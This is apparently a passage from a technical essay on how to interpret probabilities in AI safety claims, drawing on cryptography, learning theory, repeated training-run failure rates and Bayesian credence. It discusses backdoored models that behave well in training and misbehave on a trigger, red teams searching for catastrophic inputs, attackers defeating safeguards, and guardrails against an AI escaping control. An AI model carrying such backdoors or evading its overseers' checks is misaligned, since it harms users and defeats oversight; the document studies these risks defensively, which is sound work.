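The original definition also includes the written-in adversary, but its prompt must be chosen before training randomly determines the weights, so the prompt may not work on the resulting model. Once the weights are fixed, no randomness remains that could stop it from working.

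Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of *n* bits, and two different files with the same hash are called a collision. There are more strings of up to *n* bits than there are possible hashes, so some of them must collide, and a very short program could print a colliding pair. As Rogaway explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007), this means that an efficient algorithm that outputs a collision exists for any such function. People who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody knows such an algorithm, but it is hard to express what people know at a certain time in mathematics.

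The traditional solution treats the hash function as a random member of a large family, so that a collision hard-coded into an attacker's program for one member usually fails for the others. Rogaway dislikes this because the American standards agency NIST never said it had picked SHA-1 at random, and it isn't clear what the other members of the family would be. The family is less artificial for AI, because a training run does use a seed. Still, attackers want to break the one model that people use, just as codebreakers wanted a collision in the one function that NIST published.

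### Turning an attack into a known hard problem

Rogaway's remedy is to leave "collision-resistant" undefined and change the theorems that rely on it. A traditional theorem states that if an effective attack on some protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because a collision-finder exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway asks instead for a reduction, an explicit procedure that converts any attack on the protocol into a collision-finder. Anyone who knew how to break the protocol would then know how to find a collision, so nobody can know how to break it while nobody knows how to find collisions.

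One of Rogaway's examples is a scheme that signs the hash of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose a program *A* can forge signatures in this scheme. The reduction generates its own keys, runs *A*, signs the messages *A* requests, and keeps a list of their hashes. If *A* then forges a signature on a new message whose hash is already on the list, two different messages have the same hash, which is a collision. If the hash is not on the list, *A* has produced a signature on a hash that the signer never signed, and a second reduction can use it to break the underlying signature scheme. Every success of *A* falls into one of these two cases, so if *A* succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the success rates of the two converted attacks add up to at least 10 per cent. Neither attack takes much longer to run than *A*.

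Such a theorem lets users of the protocol rely on other people's failed attempts to find collisions. It doesn't show how long those attempts will keep failing, and Rogaway notes that attacks had recently broken several well-known hash functions. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, also object that nobody has defined what makes a reduction "explicitly given". There is also a reduction that ignores *A* and prints a hard-coded collision, and only that phrase excludes it. If the phrase is read strictly, to require that the proof contain the full text of every converted attack, it would also exclude some standard proofs.

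An AI counterpart would need a precisely stated problem that skilled people have long failed to solve. It would also need an explicit procedure for turning any catastrophic input for these particular weights into a solution, using roughly as much computation as finding the input. Finally, it would need a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe. Anyone can check a collision by computing two hashes, but ARC has no good catastrophe detector yet.

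Ordinary training provides no such link to a hard problem. In the first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would mean forging a digital signature, but only because a malicious trainer built in that link to hide a danger. If a developer's own testers find no catastrophic input, the developer has some evidence that such inputs are hard to find, but it comes only from people who have attacked this model or similar ones.

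### Numbers instead of "negligible"

"Negligible" describes how a function behaves as *n* grows, and sets no limit at any particular *n*. At *n* = 1,000, the negligible function 2^(−*n*/1000) equals one half, while *n*^(−10), which is not negligible, equals 10⁻³⁰. A scheme could be completely insecure at every *n* below a million and still meet the definition. Bernstein and Lange make this point about RSA, a family of encryption systems with keys of different lengths. A definition of security for the whole family does not define the security of RSA with 3,072-bit keys, which people use in practice.

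With AI it isn't even clear what *n* should be. A cryptographer can lengthen the key, which makes attacks much harder while slowing honest users only modestly. Nobody has shown that any training setting can make catastrophic inputs harder to find in the same way. The number of weights is one candidate for *n*, but a larger model may be more capable of causing harm.

Concrete security replaces "efficient" and "negligible" with numbers. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) defines a test in which an adversary submits pairs of messages to an encryption scheme. The scheme encrypts either the left message every time or the right message every time, and the adversary has to tell which. Its advantage is how much more often it answers "left" when the left messages are encrypted than when the right ones are, so an adversary that only guesses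 has an advantage of zero. The scheme's insecurity is the largest advantage any adversary can get within stated limits on computing time, number of queries and amount of encrypted text.

One of their results concerns cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages with a cipher that handles *l* bits at a time. The adversary's advantage is at most twice the insecurity of the cipher itself plus about *m*²/2^*l*, where *m* is the number of blocks encrypted. With 64-bit blocks, 8 megabytes of text is about a million blocks, and the second term is about 1 in 17 million. At 32 gigabytes, the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A user can decide from these figures when to change keys, which would not be possible if the result were only that the advantage is "negligible".

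Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from computing time because encrypted messages are usually harder to obtain than computing power. The distinction also matters for AI, because a company can watch and ban someone who sends thousands of suspicious prompts to its servers but cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded. A concrete claim about a model might be that nobody with a million hours of computing and 10,000 queries can cause a catastrophe with a probability above one in a million.

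For one fixed model, however, an adversary with a catastrophic input written into it refutes that claim with a single query, if such an input exists. Encryption has some protection because each user draws a fresh secret key, whereas everyone who uses a model faces the same weights. But written-in knowledge causes problems for encryption too. Bernstein and Lange describe an attack on a widely used elliptic-curve system that would take about 2⁸⁵ steps, far below the expected 2¹²⁸. Finding the attack would take about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, so it isn't a practical threat, but the usual concrete definition of security counts only the steps needed to run it.

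Bernstein and Lange propose accounting for the work of finding an attack by counting only attacks that a small program could print with limited computation. The size limit stops the program from simply containing the attack. This works if the knowledge written into the attack is long. For hash functions, they think the correction makes sense for outputs of about a megabyte, but they don't claim that it works for 512 bits, where a collision would fit inside the small program. A catastrophic prompt of 200 words takes up about a kilobyte, so any size limit that leaves room for a real attacker's software would also leave room for the prompt.

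### The red team as a random process

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids the adversary that has *x*\* written into it by considering one red team instead of every possible attacker. It treats the team's work as a random process that produces inputs. The randomness might include which ideas occur to the testers, which prompts an AI assistant suggests to them, and which variations they try. ARC then considers the probability that this process produces an input that sets off the catastrophe detector. Although the weights are fixed, this probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the team does not know *x*\* and would have to come across it.

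A developer who knows the probability that a single attempt produces a catastrophic input can predict a danger that the testing team's own search misses. Suppose that probability is one in a billion and the attempts are independent. A team that makes a million attempts has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such an input, so it will almost certainly report that the model passed. If attackers then make 10 billion attempts by the same methods, their chance of finding one is 99.995 per cent.

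The prediction fails if the attackers have better methods. The red team's process might produce *x*\* once in 10²⁰ attempts, while an attacker with a new technique or a leaked copy of the prompt finds it on the first try. ARC acknowledges that users may put more resources into their search than the developer did, and that people often defeat AI systems' safeguards soon after release. The red team's chance of success limits an attacker's chance only if no input is much more likely to come from the attacker than from the team. The same condition applies when the input distribution shifts.

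ARC also suggests letting the adversary choose the input distribution. In one version, inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The adversary picks the curve's centre and spread to make a catastrophe as likely as possible, and the developer then trains the model to make it less likely. Because inputs are drawn at random from the region the adversary picked, the training can also cover dangerous inputs that nobody has found. But the curve must not become too narrow, because an adversary who could shrink it to a point could place it on *x*\* and repeat the written-in attack.

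### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 ARC paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, takes another approach. It sets out a game between a defender and an attacker who can rewrite the model but cannot choose the input that triggers the failure. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees of limited size.

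1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution *D* and a normal function *f*.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function *f*\*. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must accept the normal pair or reject the backdoored one.

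The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method of defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The probability ranges over the trigger, the coin, the fresh input, and the random samples and coin flips that the defender uses. The attacker's two choices have no probabilities and are assumed to be the worst possible for the defender. Once the function and the input are fixed, whether the defender is right depends only on its own randomness.

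The trigger *x*\* has to be drawn at random after the attacker chooses *f* and before it chooses *f*\*. Suppose instead that the attacker sees *x*\* before choosing *f*, and that the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker can then choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on *x*\* and an *f*\* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender is given *f* or *f*\*, it receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no defender can do better than a coin toss.

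With the correct order and unlimited computing power, the defender's lowest achievable chance of error is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If it is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the chance of error is on the order of one in a million. To achieve this, the defender takes many small batches of sample inputs with their outputs, uses each batch to predict the output on the input in question, and takes the majority prediction. The batches are so small that most contain no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the majority prediction is usually the normal output. If the function's actual output is different, the defender rejects the input.

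Limits on computing power change the result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the class includes every polynomial-size circuit, the attacker can scramble *f*\* so well that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than random guessing. Simpler classes can be much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must come after many questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions and reject an input that takes too many.

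Christiano and colleagues designed the game as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and misbehaves later. *D* is the training distribution, *f* is a fully cooperative model and *f*\* is the deceptive one. They point out that the analogy fails at the second step, where the trigger is drawn at random, because a real model's trigger arises from its architecture and training data. A defence that learns a replacement function from samples may therefore be unreliable, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for defences that examine how the function computes its answer, such as counting a decision tree's questions, but they know of few examples.

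Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the whole training process. In the scrambling attack, a defender who had the key used to build *f*\* could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this kind of information. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, lists when defence against backdoors is possible as an open problem. It also includes the question of whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

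## Third view: count failures over repeated training runs

In the second view, the training seed varies only so that no attacker can have the right prompt written into its program. The third view makes the seed the main source of chance. It asks what share of training runs would yield a dangerous model if a developer ran the same recipe many times:

P(*p*(*W*) > *t*).

Here *W* is the set of weights a random training run produces, *p*(*W*) is the resulting model's failure rate over inputs and sampled outputs, and *t* is the highest failure rate anyone would accept.

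The case for this view is strongest before training starts, when there are no weights to test or attack and a developer can choose only the recipe. Suppose two recipes cost the same, but one yields a dangerous model in one run out of ten and the other in one run out of a thousand. Any sensible developer would pick the second, and would have to do so because of the recipes' failure rates, since no finished model exists yet. A recipe's failure rate is an ordinary frequency, like the share of castings from one mould that crack. People who start with different beliefs about it can run the recipe again and count the failures.

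Many developers run the same training procedure repeatedly. Choi and colleagues give as examples services that adapt a model to each customer's data and hospitals that retrain a published model on their own patients' records. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a plan for retraining it. Later versions need no new application if they follow the plan and meet its criteria, so the agency has to decide before anyone has trained them.

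### What δ counts

Learning theory has long used a probability of this kind. Its standard definition of successful learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the version that Stefanus (2018), in *Foundations for Machine Learning*, takes from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, a learner receives *m* examples, drawn independently from a distribution *D* and labelled by a true rule. It returns a hypothesis *h* from some class. Assuming that the class contains a perfect hypothesis, it is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some number of examples is enough to guarantee

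P(error rate of *h* on *D* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever *D* and the true rule are. The probability ranges over the training sample. ε is the share of new inputs that the finished hypothesis may get wrong, and δ is the share of training samples that may lead the learner to a worse hypothesis than that.

A small case shows how differently the two numbers behave. Suppose the learner has a million candidate rules and returns one that fits all its examples. A rule that is wrong on more than ε of inputs fits *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad rule fits them all is therefore at most a million times e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ gives

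*m* = ln(1,000,000/δ)/ε.

With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, 1,843 examples are enough. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises the number to only 3,454, but lowering ε by the same amount instead raises it to about 18 billion. A guarantee that holds "with probability 99.9999999 per cent" can therefore require only a few thousand examples, and the hypothesis it describes may still be wrong on one input in a hundred.

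Using two numbers also distinguishes recipe A from recipe B, though both have an average failure rate of 1 per cent. Under recipe A, the finished model's failure rate is zero with probability 99 per cent. Under recipe B, the rate is certain to be 1 per cent.

In the PAC definition, the randomness comes entirely from which examples the learner receives, while in a training recipe it comes from the seed. In both cases, δ is the share of possible training runs that fail, and it doesn't count anything that happens after training. A developer can estimate δ for a small model by running the recipe many times.

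### Fifty-nine runs of one recipe

Choi and colleagues did this for 36 recipes, running each one 59 times with fresh seeds, or 2,124 times in all. The recipes combined nine language models, with between 110 million and 15 billion weights, with four amounts of training data. Each run trained a detector that judges whether an answer to a question is made up. A run failed if its detector scored below 0.70 in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfection 1. Choi and colleagues call the statement they wanted to test a failure-rate claim:

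P(*S*(*h*) < τ) ≤ ε, with *h* drawn from the recipe,

where *S*(*h*) is the finished model's score on a fixed test set and τ is the pass mark. Their ε is a share of runs, so it plays the part of δ in the PAC definition.

One recipe trained the model RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below the pass mark, and several of those scored close to chance. The average was 0.884, though almost no run scored near that. Averages were misleading for other recipes too. Of the 27 recipes with an average above the pass mark, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Such failures can also go unnoticed in use, because a collapsed detector may flag nothing, just as a working one would if nothing were wrong.

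People who download models aren't told how often training fails. Choi and colleagues checked the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face: the 100 most downloaded and 200 chosen at random from the next 4,900. Four had no documentation. None of the others reported a failure rate, and only three gave results from more than one run. Two disclosed that the publisher had released the best of three runs.

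The number 59 comes from the same calculation used for clean tests on a single model. If a recipe failed in 5 per cent of runs, the chance of 59 clean runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. Zero failures in 59 runs therefore supports an upper bound of 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. BERT-base, trained on 500 examples, had no failures in 59 runs, which took about seven minutes of computing in total. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, or eight months on the same processor, for a model roughly a hundredth the size of the largest one in the study.

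A failure rate also depends on the pass mark. Of the 59 RoBERTa-base runs trained on 500 examples, none scored below 0.50, but 24 scored below 0.55 and 46 below 0.70.

Detecting made-up answers is a long way from catastrophe, but behaviour closer to safety also varies between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and training data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score on a set of unsafe requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, although random sampling of the answers accounts for some of that spread. One behaviour can vary between runs even when another is steady. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek and differed only in their seeds. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of answers without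 the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) covers the failures most like those that worry safety researchers. Its experiments used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its outputs, on a task that taught models to give risky advice. Several countermeasures aimed to stop this behaviour from spreading to conversations with different standing instructions. One set of preparatory training texts worked in every run, but with every other set, and with a rival method based on prompting, the misbehaviour spread on at least one random seed. A developer who had tried each countermeasure only once could easily have picked one that fails on the next seed.

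In these experiments, a few hundred questions are enough to tell whether a run has failed. Detecting a model that causes a catastrophe on one input in a million takes about 3 million tests. To claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 5 per cent of runs exceed that rate, a developer would need to train 59 models and test each one 3 million times without a catastrophe, for a total of 177 million tests.

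Testing the same 59 models further would hardly improve on the 5 per cent bound. If 4 per cent of a recipe's training runs produced a model certain to cause a catastrophe, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that all 59 models were harmless. To bound the average failure probability over runs at one in a million by counting failures alone, the developer would need about 3 million training runs, even if one test of each model were enough. Three million tests of one model would not establish this bound, because they all share one draw of the weights.

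### A theorem about the predictors training might produce

Nobody can train a large model 3 million times, so a bound that small needs an argument about the training process. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, for a design called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is supposed to have no goals. Training reduces a loss that measures how far the predictor's answers are from a Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed starting belief and *n* recorded statements.

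A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of some harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human control, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail can therefore release the predictor's own dangerous answers.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if the threshold is ln 2 and *H* would otherwise have a probability of one in a million, a dangerous predictor is one that raises it above about two in a million. The theorem needs four more ingredients:

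- ν_*t* is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by step *t*, and ν₀ is the distribution of untrained predictors with random starting weights.
- A loss band is a narrow range of loss, so predictors in the same band are about equally close to *P*ₙ overall.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band under ν₀.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can favour danger. Within any band, at any step, dangerous predictors are at most C_bad times as common as they were under ν₀.

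Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step,

ν_*t*(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove it, split the dangerous predictors by loss band *b*:

ν_*t*(dangerous) = Σ_*b* ν_*t*(dangerous | *b*) × ν_*t*(*b*).

By the definition of C_bad, each share ν_*t*(dangerous | *b*) is at most C_bad × ν₀(dangerous | *b*). By the definition of R_shell, that is at most C_bad × R_shell. This limit is the same for every band, so it can come out of the sum:

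ν_*t*(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_*b* ν_*t*(*b*) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The bands let training select for accuracy without weakening the bound. Random weights almost never make an accurate predictor, so training has to make accurate predictors enormously more common, including any that are also dangerous. A limit on how much more common dangerous predictors become overall would have to be large enough to cover that increase, which would make it useless. Within a band, all predictors are about equally accurate, so C_bad only has to cover any tendency of training to favor the dangerous ones.

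The theorem uses two kinds of probability. ν_*t* ranges over the random starting weights and the random choices during training, as the third view requires. But *P*ₙ determines how likely each predictor is to cause harm, and so which predictors count as dangerous. If the *n* recorded statements contain no hint of some hazard, a predictor that would cause a catastrophe may not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to *P*ₙ and not to the truth. They also have to assume that a perfect copy of *P*ₙ would be safe behind its own guardrail, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. If that copy were not safe, the most accurate band would probably be full of dangerous predictors and the bound would be close to 1.

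The proof is simple because the difficult claims are about the two constants. The theorem assumes that C_bad exists, and the bound is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards the predictor for anything that happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry in which swapping future outcomes that are indistinguishable under the starting belief should make no difference to training. Training would then not directly favour predictors that lead to harm. It could still favour them by accident if dangerous predictors shared some feature that affects training, such as unusually large gradients (the signals that determine how training changes the weights). Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether such features predict danger among predictors with similar losses. This reasoning does not cover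 a chatbot that learns from human approval, because approval is a consequence of its answers. In the risky-advice experiments, reinforcement learning without a countermeasure drove misbehaviour almost to its maximum, so training can make a bad trait far more common than it was at the start.

The argument for a small R_shell is that causing *H* takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

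Without independence, the figure can be very different. Suppose one predictor in 100 has a false belief about what harms people and makes all 10,000 mistakes because of it, while the other 99 make none. Each mistake still occurs in 1 per cent of predictors, but now 1 per cent make all of them. This is the same contrast as between recipes A and B, with mistakes in place of deployments. A network uses the same weights for every answer, so a single shared cause is plausible. The predictor with the false belief might have a higher loss and fall into a different band, but only if those 10,000 questions carry enough weight in the loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to include safety questions for this reason, and they accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss.

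Bengio and colleagues also note that neither constant is "directly computable in practice". Repeated training can still test the claim that R_shell is small. A developer could train from many random starts, record the losses, and have a red team search for dangerous predictors in the bands where training usually ends. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it, because the red team might miss some and a few hundred runs are too few to distinguish a dangerous share of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Certifying a small R_shell would require a structural argument or a reliable way to sample predictors from a chosen band. The argument about coordinated mistakes is structural, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet formally established a small R_shell for specific scenarios.

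### Programs that a team might have written

Engineers building safety-critical software ran into the problem of independence in the 1980s. They hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million.

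To examine this hope, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated each program as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write. This population could be real, or it could be the programs that would result if the project were repeated many times. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of these programs that fail on *x*. A finished program *w* has a failure rate over inputs, written here as *p*(*w*). The average of θ(*x*) over inputs equals the average failure rate of the population, E[*p*(*W*)].

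Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the model with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which each program fails gives these rates:

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.85% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.05% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.58% |

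Before a team starts work, the chance that its program will fail on a random input is 0.58 per cent, but no program it could write has that failure rate.

Now suppose two teams work without any contact. On a given input *x*, their programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, that is

E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*)).

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard for the population. In the example, the chance that both programs fail would be about 0.003 per cent under independence, but it is actually 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the other program also fails 64 per cent of the time.

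The same calculation applies to a developer who trains two models from one recipe with different seeds and uses one to check the other. Even if the seeds are independent, the models will tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that inputs and programs are interchangeable in the probability model. Exchanging them gives the chance that one random program fails on two random inputs, which is (E[*p*(*W*)])² + Var(*p*(*W*)). This chance is 0.01 per cent for recipe B but 1 per cent for recipe A, because a recipe A model that fails on any input fails on every input.

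Littlewood and Miller also let the two teams use different methods, which for AI would mean different recipes. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some of those groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average was a poor guide to any particular system.

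Eckhardt and Lee saw the same gap in hardware. Buyers want a prediction for "the device on hand", but they usually get a figure from tests of other devices of the same type. For software, even population figures are hard to get. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(*x*) for a single input would take many independently written programs, and hardly any project pays for more than a few. This is much less of a problem for small AI models, because retraining with a new seed costs far less than hiring another team of programmers.

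### When the recipe runs only once

Repeating a training run is too expensive for the largest models. One run without a failure supports an upper bound of 95 per cent on the recipe's failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, and three such runs lower the bound to 63 per cent. A developer who wants a useful figure has to get it from cheaper runs that resemble the expensive one.

The obvious candidates are smaller models trained in the same way. Choi and colleagues' results show how badly this can go. They trained four models on 500 examples of question answering, then used the same procedure to detect made-up statements in dialogue and in summaries. The entries below are failed runs out of all runs:

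| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million weights) | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base (125 million) | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million) | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

On question answering, tripling the model's size raised the failure rate for BERT but greatly lowered it for RoBERTa, a closely related family. The failure rate rose even more when the data changed to dialogue or summaries, though those runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the increase. Mistral-7B failed in 21 per cent of runs under one training recipe and 2 per cent under another that trained for longer in smaller steps. These are small models learning a narrow task from little data, a setting known for unstable training, so the failure rates of large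 models may follow a smoother pattern. Checking this would require repeated training runs of large models.

A further problem with catastrophic failures is that a small model may be harmless only because it is incapable. If it cannot plan a deception or write a working cyberattack, repeating its training run with new seeds will only produce more models that pass tests for those dangers. The failure rate could then first rise above zero at a size that the developer can afford to train only once.

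Another approach is to pretrain the model once and repeat only the later stages of training, which take less compute, as the risky-advice experiments did. This uses the full-sized model and can show that a safety method works for some seeds and not for others. But all the repeated runs start from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show how often pretraining goes wrong. That matters because Chang and colleagues found that which prompts defeat a small model's safeguards depends heavily on its pretraining run.

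Small, cheap training runs are more useful for finding bad recipes than for approving good ones. If a tenth of them produce deceptive models, the developer has good reason to change the recipe before paying for a large run. If none do, the developer has bounded the failure rate only for small models, which it doesn't plan to deploy.

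## Fourth view: the probability measures what we do not know about this model

Repeated training runs tell a developer about a recipe, but the developer will deploy one finished model. By then, training has settled whether the model's weights contain a disposition to cause a catastrophe. On the fourth view, a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that they do can only describe what somebody knows about the model. It is

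P(*p*(*w*) > *t*, given the evidence).

This formula looks like the third view's, but *w* is lower-case because the weights are fixed. The probability ranges over the possibilities that the evidence does not rule out.

Bergstra (2012) applies this reasoning to ordinary software in *Informaticology*. If we regard a program as a mathematical object and fix the conditions under which it runs, its probability of failure is 0 or 1, because those conditions determine whether it fails. A chatbot that samples its answers can have a failure rate in between, such as one in a million, but that rate is fixed too, so it either exceeds *t* or it doesn't.

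The practical case for this view is that someone has to decide whether to deploy this model, using everything they know about it. Suppose recipe A, which yields one dangerous model in 100, has just produced a model. An auditor examines it with a method that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, if the method flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 1 per cent to

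(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

If the method doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. The audit has changed only the credence. The recipe's failure rate is still one in 100, and the model's own is still 0 or 1. Any sensible developer would still act on the new credence.

### Does a single case have a probability of its own?

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that all probabilities are of this kind. He wrote "Probability does not exist" in capitals, in a passage that Fowlie quotes, and compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in fairies and witches. He still thought people should use probabilities, but as statements of their own uncertainty, whatever its source. People may not know the relevant laws, there may be no such laws, or they may lack precise data. They may also know the laws but be unable to do the calculations,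 like a developer who has all the weights.

Frequencies still matter on this view. Fowlie explains that if someone knows how often a program prints 1 in the long run, knows nothing else relevant, and regards its runs as interchangeable, their credence that the next run will print 1 must equal that frequency. Likewise, a developer who knows only that recipe A yields one dangerous model in 100 should have a credence of 1 per cent that their model from A is dangerous. After the audit, the developer knows more about this particular model, so their credence can differ from the frequency.

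On the rival view, a single case can have an objective probability, called a propensity, which is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. A radioactive atom, for example, would have a definite chance of decaying in the next hour whatever anyone believed. A training run with a physically random seed could have a propensity to yield a dangerous model, and a chatbot with a physically random decoder could have a propensity to give a harmful answer.

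However, a propensity requires an outcome that is still open. Whether a finished set of weights has a catastrophic input is a mathematical question, like whether a particular large number is prime, so there is no physical tendency left to measure. Someone who believes in propensities can therefore reject de Finetti's general thesis and still accept the fourth view for a finished model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests treating the interpretations as analyses of different concepts, which would allow both kinds of probability to exist.

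If a probability describes someone's knowledge, two people can give different numbers for the same weights. Bergstra imagines a one-in-a-million chance that an engineer is malicious, and near certainty that a malicious engineer could hide a serious fault. Suppose colleagues discovered the malice but somebody deleted the record. An assessor who never saw the record would put the chance of such a fault at about one in a million, while one who had seen it would be almost certain there was one. Bergstra asks whether a judgement about a program should depend so heavily on fragments of its history. De Finetti would say it must, because the two assessors have different evidence. Anyone who publishes such a number therefore has to state the evidence behind it.

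### Knowing the weights without knowing what they do

A developer who has the weights has every fact that determines how the model responds to each input, apart from the random draws. The remaining unknown is the result of a calculation that would take too long. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of whether any 256-bit string makes the hash function SHA-256 output 256 zeros. The program is public and the answer is already fixed, but checking every string would take 2²⁵⁶ runs, or about 10⁷⁷.

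It is still possible to make a reasonable guess. If the program's outputs behave like independent random strings, each has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being all zeros. The chance that at least one of them is all zeros is then

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A language model has even more inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

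Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an answer of 63 per cent here. It assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what a person knows, so anyone who knows the program must be certain of the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore needs a notion of probability for reasoners with limited computing power. The ARC researcher quoted earlier describes it as the best guess of a smart gambler who can do only so much calculation. This gambler might put the chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even at 50 per cent, and treat it as unrelated to who will win the next election.

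The Alignment Research Center gives an example that is close to the problem of a rare catastrophic input. Imagine a method for generating functions that take one of *N* possible inputs and output 0 or 1. Half of the functions it generates output 0 on every input, and the other half output 1 on exactly one input. Telling the two kinds apart is computationally infeasible. For one function from this source, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 on a random input is

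½ × 0 + ½ × 1/*N* = 1/(2*N*).

The function's true failure rate is either 0 or 1/*N*, so the estimate is certain to be wrong about it. With a million inputs, for example, the estimate is one in 2 million, but the true rate is either 0 or one in a million. The estimate is still the right probability to use when betting on the output for one random input.

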